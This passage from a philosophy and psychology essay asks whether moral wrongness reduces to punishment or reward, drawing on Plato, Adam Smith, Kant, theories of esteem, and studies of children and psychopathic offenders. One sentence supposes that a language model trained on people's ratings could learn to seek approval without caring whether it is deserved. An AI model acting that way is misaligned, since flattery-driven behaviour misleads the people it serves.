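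Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for the whole strategy in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet much like Earth whose people also use "good" and "right" to guide conduct, but where a different property regulates the use of those words. If Boyd's theory were correct, the two peoples would be talking about different things, as two people are when one uses "bank" to mean a river bank and the other a financial one. But when an Earthling says an act is wrong and someone from the other planet denies it, they seem to disagree. A naturalist may answer that this impression is unreliable, or that the words' shared role in guiding conduct helps to fix what they refer to. A sanction account faces the same problem on Earth, because the villager and the visitor who argue about the water live under different penalties but seem to be arguing about the same thing.

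The case against the claim that "wrong" means "actually punished" is therefore about as strong as such arguments get. It is harder to dismiss the claim that being wrong consists in facts about punishment, whatever the word means. Its defenders can always appeal to more hypothetical penalties, or to penalties that better people would impose. But the examples suggest that these changes give the right verdict only by bringing in something other than punishment, such as a rule, a harm or what someone deserves. This argument rests on the changes philosophers have tried so far, and a cleverer change might avoid the problem.

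### Why process remains open

All of these arguments depend on what competent speakers say about cases. Such speakers hear no contradiction in an obligation that carries no risk, refuse to call the teacher's lesson wrong, and find Moore's question open. A psychologist who thinks that moral judgement is learned from reward can accept all of this and ask how the speakers came to talk that way. Parents tell children that stealing is wrong "even if nobody sees", and look pleased when a child repeats it. A child raised this way might well grow up to insist that "wrong" doesn't mean "punished", and she would be correct even if she learned it from her parents' approval.

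Skinner offered explanations of this kind. According to another passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, a man supports a religion because of the contingencies that the religious agency has arranged, not because he is devout, and other people teach him to call what he feels "devotion". Hart and Moore neither refute nor support the corresponding claim about someone who says "wrong".

Mill distinguished more clearly than most between where the desire to punish comes from and what people imply when they call an act wrong. He thought the desire grew out of the animal impulse to hit back, widened by sympathy and intelligence, and that this impulse has nothing moral in it until concern for the good of society directs it. He could be right about either matter and wrong about the other.

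The philosophical argument implies that a reward theory of judgement must explain more than how people predict penalties. If calling an act wrong were only predicting a penalty, a learner that kept a running estimate of penalties would already have most of what moral judgement requires. The man fined for keeping wallets has such an estimate, and so does the woman who got away with it, though hers is positive. The theory has to explain how she can correctly expect no penalty and still think that she deserves one.

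## Wanting to be judged well and wanting to deserve it

A woman who believes that she deserves a penalty may not mind, as long as nobody finds out. Her judgement of what she did differs from what she cares about. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people who do right want anything more than a good reputation and its benefits.

### Gyges' ring and the just man thought unjust

In *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon challenge Socrates to show that justice is worth having apart from its consequences. Glaucon reports the common view that justice is like exercise or medical treatment, which people put up with for the results. On this view, people would most like to do injustice and escape punishment, and they most fear suffering injustice without being able to retaliate. Few can count on escaping punishment, so people agree neither to do injustice nor to suffer it, and they call whatever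 the agreement requires "just".

Glaucon tells the story of Gyges to show that people keep the agreement unwillingly. Gyges, a shepherd, takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better, but offers no evidence except his confidence that everyone privately agrees. Even if he is right, he has made a prediction about motives, and his story depends on our seeing the murder as unjust.

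In his second case, Glaucon imagines a perfectly unjust man whom everyone thinks just, and a perfectly just man whom everyone thinks wicked until he dies. The just man must have no good reputation, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether he cared about justice or about the honours. He will be whipped, racked, blinded and impaled, while the unjust man rules the city and can afford finer sacrifices to the gods. Glaucon asks which of them is happier.

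Glaucon's brother Adeimantus blames education. Parents and tutors tell boys to be just for the sake of reputation, and poets promise that the gods will load the just man's oaks with acorns. A clever boy will conclude that he needs only the reputation. Adeimantus thinks that if people had taught the boy from childhood that injustice is the worst thing a soul can contain, he would have guarded himself against it. A reward theorist can accept much of this, since it implies that boys come to care about whatever their elders praise. But the clever boy's plan requires him to know the difference between being just and seeming just.

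### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), agreed that people want approval for its own sake, but thought they also want to deserve it. He called the first desire the love of praise and the second the love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to be a proper object of approval even if nobody ever gives it. He said that the two often blend, and that a man may not know which of them moved him.

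Smith relies mainly on the case of groundless praise to argue that the desire to deserve praise does not come entirely from the desire for praise. Suppose the owner of a lost wallet gets it back in the post and writes a warm letter of thanks to the wrong passenger. If that passenger wanted only praise, the letter should please him as much as one he had earned. Smith thought it would give a sensible man little pleasure, because someone who praises us for what we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". The passenger who did post the wallet, by contrast, can take satisfaction in having done so even if no letter ever comes.

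Smith knew that many people enjoy praise they haven't earned, which he called vanity. His cases therefore show at most that people *can* want to deserve praise. A reward theorist may add that a man who has been caught lying in the past will feel uneasy about false praise out of habit, even when he is sure nobody will expose him. That would explain the unease, but it is less clear that it explains why some people write back to correct the mistake and lose the praise.

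Smith also cites murderers who confessed although nobody suspected them. He concludes that their horror of being blameworthy overcame their dread of blame. This evidence is weaker than he suggests because, by his own account, the murderers wanted to be hated less as well as to deserve less hatred. They hoped to turn other people's horror into compassion and to die forgiven.

A subtler argument is that we often want praise as evidence that our work is good. Smith noticed that poets suffered terribly from criticism. Racine, for example, resolved to give up writing for the stage after the cool reception of his *Phaedra*. But Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, whom Smith knew and considered the greatest mathematicians of his time, never seemed uneasy when the public ignored their work. A mathematician can check a proof, but a young poet can hardly be certain that his poem is beautiful, so he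 needs other people to tell him. This difference would be hard to explain if poets and mathematicians wanted only praise. However, poets may just depend more on the public for a living, and Smith was relying on anecdotes.

He conceded that praise matters for more than its value as evidence. A man who bribes all his judges wins his lawsuit but learns nothing about whether he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find out, he would never have bribed them.

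Smith thought that in every "well-formed mind" the desire to deserve praise is stronger than the desire to receive it. The economist and philosopher Geoffrey Brennan disputes this in *Self-esteem and social esteem*. If it were true, he argues, people would take care to remove distortions from their views of themselves, and being watched would make little difference to their conduct. He thinks the evidence suggests otherwise, and experiments on behaviour under observation bear on the second prediction. Brennan's objection concerns which desire is stronger and does not challenge Smith's claim that there are two.

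### Whether the impartial spectator is an imagined audience

Smith held that we approve or disapprove of our own conduct on the same principle as we do other people's. To do so, we have to look at it as an "impartial spectator" would, that is, a well-informed person with no stake in the matter. The woman with the wallet would have to ask what she would think of a stranger who did the same.

This raises the suspicion that the spectator is only an imagined source of praise, and Smith encourages it. He says that a man who has done well in secret anticipates the applause he would receive if people knew, and he compares this man to soldiers who die for a fame they will never enjoy. A reward theorist can say that good things have followed applause so often that even the thought of it has become rewarding. The love of praiseworthiness would then be the love of praise from an imagined audience.

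Smith answers that the imagined judge (the "man within") and the real audience (the "man without") have different jurisdictions. The man without may applaud someone for a thing he never did, and the man within can tell him that he is despicable for accepting the applause. Smith says that praise and blame express what other people's sentiments are, while praiseworthiness and blameworthiness express what those sentiments "naturally ought to be". A person who wanted only the pleasure of imagined applause would have no reason to imagine a judge who knows the facts. He could imagine an ignorant admirer instead, which Smith thinks is roughly what the vain man does.

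One might still say that the man who satisfies the inner judge does so for the pleasure of self-approval, but the pleasure alone doesn't show this. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, had already attacked the theory that all desires are forms of self-love. Moran (2025), in *Self-love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, takes Butler's argument to depend on separating the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, what it aims at. The passenger who wants the owner to have her wallet back is the subject of that desire, and the object is her having the wallet. He will probably be pleased when she gets it, because that is what he wanted.

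Smith's answer rebuts the claim that the spectator is just another admirer, but it uses the word "ought". If an act is praiseworthy *because* the spectator would praise it, we need to know which spectator, and we again face the difficulties of choosing an ideal observer. If the spectator praises the act because it is praiseworthy, the standard doesn't depend on the spectator, who is a way of applying it. Smith's text can be read either way.

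Smith also admitted how much the inner judge depends on real people. When everyone around an innocent man condemns him, the spectator seems to acquit him "with fear and hesitation". Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse had broken on the wheel for murdering his own son. A monk urged Calas to confess, and Calas used his last words to ask whether the monk could really believe him guilty. Smith explains that nobody knows perfectly what he is capable of, so other people's distrust can make a man doubt himself. This fits both the view that praise serves as evidence and the view that people learn conscience from others and need others to maintain it.

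Smith thought that Calas's only comfort was a God who knows the truth. But he observed that people judge even God's supposed rewards. A preacher had told the officers of a French regiment that a single day of their hardships might have earned them eternal happiness if they had offered it to God, but that they had suffered for nothing because they had offered it to the world. Smith found it contrary to all our moral sentiments that a monk's discomforts should count for more than a soldier's whole life of service. This complaint would make no sense if "deserving" meant only "going to be rewarded by the highest judge".

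### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper separates motive from conduct more sharply than any of Smith's. The shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer, even a child, the same price as everyone else, which duty requires but which is also good for business. As Higher Philosophy's *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* renders the passage, the customer is honestly served, but we can't infer that the shopkeeper acted from duty. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts two shopkeepers, one who gives correct change to attract customers and another who would rather cheat and gives correct change only because cheating is forbidden. For Kant, only the second man's act has moral worth.

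Their motives would show if the risks changed. Suppose a shopkeeper gains 1 by overcharging a child but loses business worth 50 if the parents find out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss is 5, so the first shopkeeper is honest. If it is one in a hundred, the expected loss is only 0.5, so he cheats. The second shopkeeper charges the same price in both cases. Gyges' ring is the limiting case, in which the chance of discovery is zero.

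Many readers find it strange that Kant reserves moral worth for the man who has to overcome a wish to cheat, and Velleman calls the claim one of the most puzzling in the *Groundwork*. One can reject it and still accept that the first shopkeeper does the right thing for a reason unrelated to its being right. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant also describes an impartial spectator, who could never take pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a good will. He distinguished being happy from being *worthy* of happiness, much as Smith distinguished being praised from deserving praise.

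### The economy of esteem

The first shopkeeper's motive may be unimpressive, but customers would be well served in a town full of such shopkeepers. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, argue that the wish for good opinion can sustain a whole system of norms. Their argument addresses a puzzle about enforcement, which is why people who won't take the trouble to keep the street clean would take the trouble to scold those who litter. They answer that nobody has to scold, because people care what others think of them. If someone drops a wrapper and knows a neighbour saw it, the neighbour has already imposed a penalty without any effort.

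Esteem is an odd kind of sanction because nobody can give it at will. Thinking well of someone means evaluating them, which depends on how they seem. A publisher can pay a professor to praise a book but not to admire it. Esteem is also partly comparative. An owner who doesn't clean up after his dog will attract more contempt in a town where most owners do than in one where nobody does. The mess is the same in both towns, so the amount of contempt is a poor measure of how wrong it was to leave it.

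The political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". If a man is kind only when I am looking, his kindness is poor evidence that he is a kind man. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018) applies the point to companies, which earn little esteem for good deeds done to shape their reputations. Brennan and Pettit reply that this is a smaller obstacle to winning esteem than it looks. We would think someone wholly indifferent to others' opinion shameless, and if vanity had driven Oskar Schindler to save his Jewish workers, we would still rank him far above a modest man who did nothing.

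A person can pursue esteem without thinking about it, which Brennan and Pettit call *virtual* pursuit. For example, a civil servant may work conscientiously out of habit and conviction, and never think about her reputation. But if her colleagues stopped respecting her for her work, she would notice and start to change. Her wish for esteem would influence her conduct only then. This makes Kant's question harder to answer, even for her, because she cannot tell by introspection what she would do in a situation that never arises.

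The theory explains why people comply with a norm better than it explains which norm they comply with. Brennan and Pettit themselves say that esteem can support a norm of revenge, which may do more harm than good. Pettit's *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View* (2018) adds that esteem can support norms by which a dominant class keeps others down, much as honour among thieves may require hurting people. Blank finds a more general challenge in Claude-Adrien Helvétius, an eighteenth-century materialist who thought that people esteem whatever serves their interests. On that view, esteem will follow interest when interest and virtue conflict. An economy of esteem can function perfectly among villagers who despise anyone for giving water to a traveller of the wrong caste.

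Pettit does offer an account of where some of the content comes from. He imagines a society of rough equals who have language but no norms. They rely on each other for information, such as whether the fish are back in the river, and they stop helping anyone who misleads them. They also gossip, so someone who lies to one neighbour loses the trust of many. As a result, people generally tell the truth, although each would sometimes gain by lying. Pettit argues that they would then come to see truth-telling as a norm, teach it to children and newcomers, and entitle others to censure them for breaking it. They would even accept excuses. If the setting sun made unripe blackberries look ripe and I told you they were ripe, you would only lose a useful informant by shunning me.

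Brennan came to doubt whether this was enough. Pettit (2022), in *Making Normative Sense of Social Norms*, reports his worry as "interest in, interest out", meaning that norms built on self-interest can only be advice about how to serve it. Pettit replies that a story about how norms could have arisen can also explain how they came to count as demands. The reply is plausible as psychology, since people often come to value for its own sake something they first wanted for its results, but it doesn't show that people are right to accept those demands.

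### Whether judging an act wrong moves the judge

Both the esteem theorists and their critics ask what makes people act on their moral judgements. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it, though other desires may be stronger. *Externalism* is the view that the judgement motivates people only if they also have a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right, which they could lack.

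Sparks writes in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that moral judgements are like beliefs, because we try to get them right, and like desires, because they seem to move us. But according to the Humean theory of motivation, nothing can be both a belief and a desire. If internalism and the Humean theory are true, then moral judgements can't be ordinary beliefs, which is one argument for non-cognitivism.

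The usual argument for externalism uses the example of the *amoralist*. Suppose the woman on the bus agrees that keeping the wallet was wrong. She can say why, and she recognises wrong acts as reliably as anyone, but an act's wrongness doesn't move her at all. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can conceive of such a person, so judgement doesn't guarantee motivation. Following R. M. Hare, internalists have answered that she uses "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean "what other people call wrong".

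In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a machine. People disagree about whether the blind speaker has mastered those words, so the amoralist's correct use of "wrong" doesn't settle whether she has mastered that word. He defended a weaker internalism, on which someone who judges an act wrong is either motivated to avoid it or practically irrational. This allows for a severely depressed person who knows she ought to visit her sick father but feels no motivation to go.

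Michael Smith also made an objection to externalism known as the "fetishism" argument. A man intends to vote for one party, and a friend persuades him that it would be right to vote for another. If he is a good and strong-willed person, his motivation will change along with his judgement. The externalist has to explain this change by a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith argued that the man would then care about the people his vote would help only as a way of doing right, whereas good people care directly about honesty, fairness, and their children and friends. In Smith's view, someone whose only basic concern was to do the right thing would have made a fetish of morality.

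The objection could also apply to Adam Smith, whose wise man wants to be "what ought to be approved of". A man who helps his neighbour in order to become a proper object of admiration seems to be thinking about himself when he should be thinking about his neighbour.

Critics including Hallvard Lillehammer and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir have replied on behalf of externalism. One reply is that the desire to do right can *cause* someone to start caring about something for its own sake, as when a man visits a lonely neighbour out of duty and then grows fond of the neighbour. Another is that it is sometimes admirable to act only because one thinks something is right. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient and still treat him gently because she thinks she should. Brennan and Pettit's idea of virtual control suggests a third reply. The nurse may have the desire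 to do right all along but usually act from kindness, so that the desire moves her only when kindness fails. These replies seem to show that externalists need not be describing a fetishist, but they don't refute the weaker internalism.

A reward theorist might hope that internalism is true, because a learned value also both represents something, the expected reward, and moves the learner. Sparks finds this likeness insufficient. A person who makes a moral judgement can step back from her own motives and ask whether it would be good to act on them, but a running estimate of reward gives a learner no way to ask that. The depressed daughter raises another problem. If judging were just having a motivating value, she could not judge that she ought to go and yet feel no pull at all.

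### The standard behind the wish

A dog can want a pat on the head without any idea of why it gets one. But a person who wants to be *judged* well must suppose that the judges apply a standard she could meet or fail. To want to *deserve* a good judgement, she must also accept a standard herself. In a passage that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) quote, H. L. A. Hart described such acceptance as a standing disposition to treat a pattern of conduct as a guide for oneself and a standard for criticism.

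This counts against a simple reduction of meaning. If "praiseworthy" meant "praised", refusing praise as unearned would make no sense. It is a much weaker objection to defining "praiseworthy" as what a well-informed and impartial spectator *would* praise.

The desire to deserve praise is almost no evidence against reducing moral facts to facts about reward and punishment. The sons of a family that pursues a vendetta may want very much to deserve their grandfather's respect, but accepting the family's standard doesn't make it correct. An error theorist can agree with everything Adam Smith says about praiseworthiness while denying that anything is really worthy of praise.

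The consequences for a reduction of process are mixed. The wish to be judged well can't explain all moral judgement, because it presupposes people who already judge. But each child is born among such people and could learn their standards through their approval. A learner whose only feedback was people's approval, such as a language model trained on their ratings, might also learn to do whatever wins approval without caring whether it is deserved. The first judges need not have started with a moral standard. Pettit's villagers begin by asking who can be relied on about the fish, and a learner that tracks past results could answer that. A theory of learned reward would have to explain how they later come to blame a liar whose lie did them no harm and whom they will never need again.

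## Interviews with children and offenders: telling wrong acts from punished ones

Psychologists can ask young children what makes an act wrong. The most direct method is to describe an act that a child calls wrong, then ask whether it would still be wrong without something that usually comes with wrongdoing. The interviewer may say that no rule forbids the act, that the teacher allows it, or that nobody would punish it. If "wrong" means "punished" to the child, she should stop calling the act wrong when told that nobody would punish it.

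These changes are not equivalent, because a girl who hears that her teacher allows hitting may still expect her mother to be angry about it. Only the question about punishment directly tests whether "wrong" means "punished", and the best-known studies since the 1970s have asked about rules and authority instead. Their results are still relevant because the person who makes a classroom rule is usually the one who punishes children for breaking it.

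### Piaget's questions and Kohlberg's first stage

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children about lies, accidents, punishment and the rules of marbles. Some of the youngest told him that lying is naughty because grown-ups punish it, and that lies would be all right if nobody punished them. Somewhat older children said that lies would be wrong even without punishment, and the oldest explained that lying destroys trust.

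Piaget also told children about a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups while opening a door, and another who broke one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier. A learner whose parents scold in proportion to the damage would rank the boys the same way. Older children paid more attention to what each boy had been trying to do. According to Barrett's (2026) summary of the theory in *Morality*, moral development begins in obedience to authority and moves towards an autonomous morality based on moral rules.

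The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg turned this into a theory with three levels, each divided into two stages. At the preconventional level people judge by reward and punishment, at the conventional level by rules that others impose, and at the postconventional level by their own moral reasoning. Someone at stage 1 thinks that an act is wrong if it leads to punishment, and so comes close to accepting that "wrong" just means "leads to punishment".

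Kohlberg gave boys and young men dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Scorers compared each boy's reasons with examples in a manual, regardless of whether he thought Heinz should steal the drug. One boy might say that Heinz shouldn't steal it because the police would catch him, and another that he should because people would blame him for his wife's death. Both reasons could count as stage 1. The scorers then averaged the stages, weighting each by how often the boy used it. If 60% of his reasons matched stage 1 and 40% matched stage 2, his score was 100 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) = 140.

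This method is poorly suited to finding out whether young children equate wrong with punished. Theft is illegal, punished and widely thought wrong, so the dilemma does not separate these things. A boy who mentions prison has not said what he would think if there were no prisons, and he may mention it only because it is easier to describe than the druggist's rights. Heinz's problem also sets one norm against another, and a five-year-old who finds it confusing may still be certain that it is wrong to push someone off a swing.

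Scoring reasons also assumes that people's verdicts depend on the reasons they give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, Kohlberg assumed that his participants were engaged in some form of reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later told adults about a brother and sister who commit incest but take extraordinary precautions against conceiving. Many condemned the pair because a child might have birth defects, and when Haidt reminded them of the precautions, they kept the verdict but could not defend it. If adults can hold a firm moral judgement and misreport its basis, a small child who says "because you'd get told off" may be doing the same.

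### Taking away the rule

From the mid-1970s, Elliot Turiel, and later Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others, used simpler questions that contrasted moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, with conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class without permission. In their theory, a conventional rule is an arbitrary arrangement that helps a group run smoothly, and someone with the right authority can change it. A moral rule doesn't depend on anyone's authority, and breaking it typically harms somebody or violates their rights.

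In the *moral/conventional task*, an interviewer describes a simple offence and asks whether it is wrong and how serious it is, then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but reject hitting or pulling hair even with the teacher's permission.

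Blair, Marsh and colleagues report in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* that Smetana found the distinction between moral and conventional rules at 39 months of age. They add that the distinction isn't just a matter of seriousness, because people rate some breaches of convention as worse than some moral offences but still treat the conventions as easier to change. People mention the rule when they explain why talking in class is wrong, but are more likely to mention the victim's suffering when the offence is hitting.

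Teachers punish both talking and hitting. If a child used "wrong" to mean "what my teacher punishes", the teacher's permission should make hitting acceptable too. The children's answers therefore count against stage 1 as a description of what three-year-olds mean. They don't directly contradict the answers of the small children who told Piaget that unpunished lies are fine, because a lie often has no visible victim and a young child may treat the rule against lying as a convention.

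Smetana also asked children about an offence they could not have heard of. In one version "X has done dool" and made Y cry, and in another X has done dool and the teacher told him off. Blair and colleagues report that children treated dool as a moral offence when it made someone cry and as a conventional one when it led to a telling-off. So if the rule changed, they were readier to excuse dool in the version where it was explicitly punished. No child had ever been rewarded or scolded for dool, so they must have worked out from its consequences whether it was a moral or a conventional offence.

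Evidence from outside middle-class Western samples counts against the theory that children sort offences by whether there is a victim. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) lists counterexamples. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly "moral" answers about mixed-sex bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States said that privately washing a toilet with the national flag was a serious moral offence. Some Orthodox Jewish children judged religious rules to be independent of authority, even though breaking them hurt nobody.

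These cases weaken the claim that people make moral judgements only about harm, injustice and violated rights, but they don't support the idea that "wrong" means "punished". If anything, they show that the range of acts people consider wrong regardless of what authorities say is wider than Turiel expected. They do suggest that a community can teach its children which acts to judge this way.

### Whipping, spanking and permission

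Kelly and colleagues then asked whether harm reliably produces the moral pattern. They noticed that researchers had almost always asked about playground harms, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers. So they surveyed 1,635 adults online. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the conduct was OK. In one of the stories, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other.

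| Harmful act | "OK" where authority had not prohibited it | "OK" where authority had prohibited it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse during military training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues found that authority affected participants' answers in every story. They also found that many participants accepted an officer's whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. In a story about slavery, 11% said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said it was OK in the American South, a much smaller difference than the researchers' word "dramatic" suggests. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harmful acts don't always produce the pattern of answers that Turiel's school calls moral.

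The table also shows that, even where nobody had prohibited the act, 86% of people said pulling hair was not OK, 85% said the same about abusing a prisoner, 56% about spanking and 42% about military training. In every story, many people condemned a permitted act, so they were not using "wrong" to mean "forbidden". The survey is stronger evidence against the idea that people sort all offences into two distinct kinds than against the idea that they distinguish wrong acts from forbidden ones.

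It is also unclear what the participants were judging. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is both hurting people and disobeying his superiors. Someone who thinks rough treatment prepares commandos for capture could condemn him only for the disobedience. In most of the stories, people's answers also depended on which version they read first, and Kelly and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this effect.

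Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza ran a modified version of the study and asked participants for their reasons. They proposed that people treat an offence as independent of authority if they think it involves both harm and either injustice or a violation of rights. That would explain the results for military training, because volunteers who accept rough treatment may have no complaint. Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*, and the dispute is partly about what Turiel's school had originally claimed. The amended theory seems closer to the truth, but "injustice" is a moral word. If people must first judge that a harm is unjust, the task doesn't show how they reach that judgement.

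Researchers also dispute whether moral judgements depend on harm or feeling. Kelly and colleagues asked about funeral cannibalism to test Shaun Nichols's proposal that people treat rules as moral when strong feelings back them. The proposal seemed to predict that disgust would make people condemn the practice everywhere, but 74% accepted it in foreign cultures and 56% in Northern California. Royzman (2011) describes earlier research in which thoughts about harm predicted better than negative feelings whether people moralised spitting at a dinner table or sibling incest. This counts against a theory that judging an act wrong is simply finding the thought of it unpleasant. But people may also look for a harm after condemning something, as Haidt's participants apparently did. Barrett (2026) still calls the boundary of the moral unresolved.

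### Children who correct a puppet

Interviews favour children who are good at answering questions. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, instead watched what two- and three-year-olds did. An experimenter taught a child a simple new game, and after they had played it, a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In the control condition the puppet did exactly the same thing where it was not a mistake, so the children were not just reacting to an odd movement.

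According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, protested against a puppet's mistakes in normative language. One child said, "No! It does not go like this!" The puppet hadn't taken anything from the children, and nobody had offered them a reward for speaking up. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) made the same act a mistake at one location and correct at another, so a child who had simply learned to dislike it would object in both places.

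Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude that children of two or three already understand the rules of such games as applying to anyone. In *Young children enforce social norms*, Schmidt and Tomasello add that individualistic motives don't easily explain the protests. They think children are coming to identify with their group and want to preserve its ways of doing things.

A protest is itself a small sanction, and here the child imposes it because the puppet broke a rule. The rule comes before the sanction, as Durkheim described. But the experiments show less about *moral* norms than the word "normative" suggests. Moving a piece wrongly in a game is a mistake, like moving a chess rook diagonally, and a child can object to it without thinking the puppet is bad. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much protest can reveal about early normative understanding.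 A child might object because she was surprised that the puppet didn't play as the adult had.

Rewards may have played a part before the experiment, even though the experiment itself offered none. The adult had just shown the child how the game goes, and most three-year-olds have seen adults correct people and have enjoyed being right. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) taught new game rules to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. A child's intervention predicted whether the other child would adopt her rule, so correcting a peer tends to bring a result that the child may find rewarding.

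Children in small rural communities protested at least as much as urban children, and the style of protest varied between societies. The researchers had expected the rural children to protest less, since people who all know each other can rely on reputation. In Medical Xpress' *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (2021), one of the researchers said the next step was to find out whether children learn from adults and older children how to react to rule-breaking.

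### Offenders who learn poorly from punishment

If people learn from punishment which acts are wrong, those who learn little from punishment should be poor at telling which acts are wrong. Offenders with psychopathy seem to be a natural test of this. Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* characterises the condition by callousness, a diminished capacity for remorse, superficial charm, proneness to boredom and poor control of behaviour.

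James Blair has also proposed how punishment could teach the difference between moral and conventional offences without an adult imposing it. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, he treats the victim's distress as the punishment. A boy hits his sister, she cries, and he finds her crying unpleasant. After a few such episodes, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. In the learning rule, her crying is a negative r, which lowers his V for hitting even when their parents are out. Blair says that people with psychopathy have severe difficulty with this kind of learning. Because they never learned to find other people's pain aversive in this way, the account predicts that they think of hitting as just another thing that teachers forbid.

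Blair tested this in 1995 with ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic offenders failed to separate moral offences from conventional ones, such as talking in class, but in the opposite direction from the one he expected. As Levy describes it, they tended to say that no offence was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They also mentioned the welfare of victims less often than the other offenders. Blair suggested that they wanted to convince the staff that their treatment had worked, and offenders who hope for release have good reason to do so.

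In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were moral offences and half were conventional, and asked them to say which were which. Calling every act morally wrong would get half of the answers wrong, so offenders could no longer make a good impression by being strict. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of psychopathy helped to explain their performance, as did other factors such as IQ.

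Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people *cannot* know what is morally wrong. Their study is more convincing than Blair's because it was larger and because the offenders gained nothing by calling everything wrong. It could still have missed a weak relationship, since with 109 people a simple correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

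Studies that score the reasons people give for moral judgements have had mixed results. Chandler and Moran tested 60 delinquent boys aged 14 to 17 and 20 other boys on moral reasoning, understanding of convention, empathy and several other measures. The delinquents showed developmental delays on all of them, and some of the measures distinguished the more psychopathic boys from the less psychopathic ones. Several earlier studies of adults using Kohlberg-style measures found no such deficit. A boy may also know that hitting is wrong but be bad at explaining why.

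An offender, like the amoralist whom philosophers imagine, might sort the acts perfectly by using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study of American online workers designed to separate people's own moral judgements from their beliefs about what others judge wrong. Some participants said whether they personally found an act in a dilemma acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's. The participants were not prisoners, and dilemmas are harder to judge than playground offences, so the result doesn't contradict Aharoni's.

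If offenders who learn poorly from punishment can still tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, that counts against the simplest reduction of process, which equates the verdict with a negative V. But a high psychopathy score doesn't directly measure how badly someone learns from punishment, and someone who learns poorly from it may still learn from it sometimes. An offender could also have learned the verdicts from praise for giving the right answer.

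### How the distinction was learned

The children's answers do count against purely model-free learning. Suppose a teacher has scolded a boy so often for talking in class that his V for talking is −4. An interviewer asks him to imagine that the teacher allows it, and he says that talking would then be fine. A model-free value would still be −4, because the boy has only listened to a question. He must have some idea of where the scoldings come from and what would stop them. He may have merely learned what to say about talking in class, but that explanation is less plausible for dool, which he had never heard of.

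Model-based learning can reproduce the whole pattern. Blair and colleagues explain judgements about convention by expected anger. When the teacher drops the rule against talking, the child no longer expects her to be angry, so talking becomes acceptable. Dropping the rule against hitting doesn't stop the victim from crying. A child who predicted both kinds of bad outcome would therefore answer like the children in Smetana's studies, without any further idea of a moral norm. But such a child would have learned from another child's pain as well as from adults' punishments. To call both "punishment" is to use the word much more broadly than Austin or Mill did.

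Other theories predict the same answers. Turiel and his followers think children work out the distinction through dealing with other people, for example by noticing that being hit hurts whatever the teacher says. Some philosophers, including Susan Dwyer, have argued that the distinction appears so early and so widely that knowledge of it is probably innate. Skinner thought that the right reinforcement could lead people to judge virtually anything right or wrong, and he could point to the villages where children think it morally wrong to call a teacher by their first name. Children old enough to be interviewed have had at least three years in which to see siblings cry, hear explanations and be scolded, and their answers are consistent with all of these theories.

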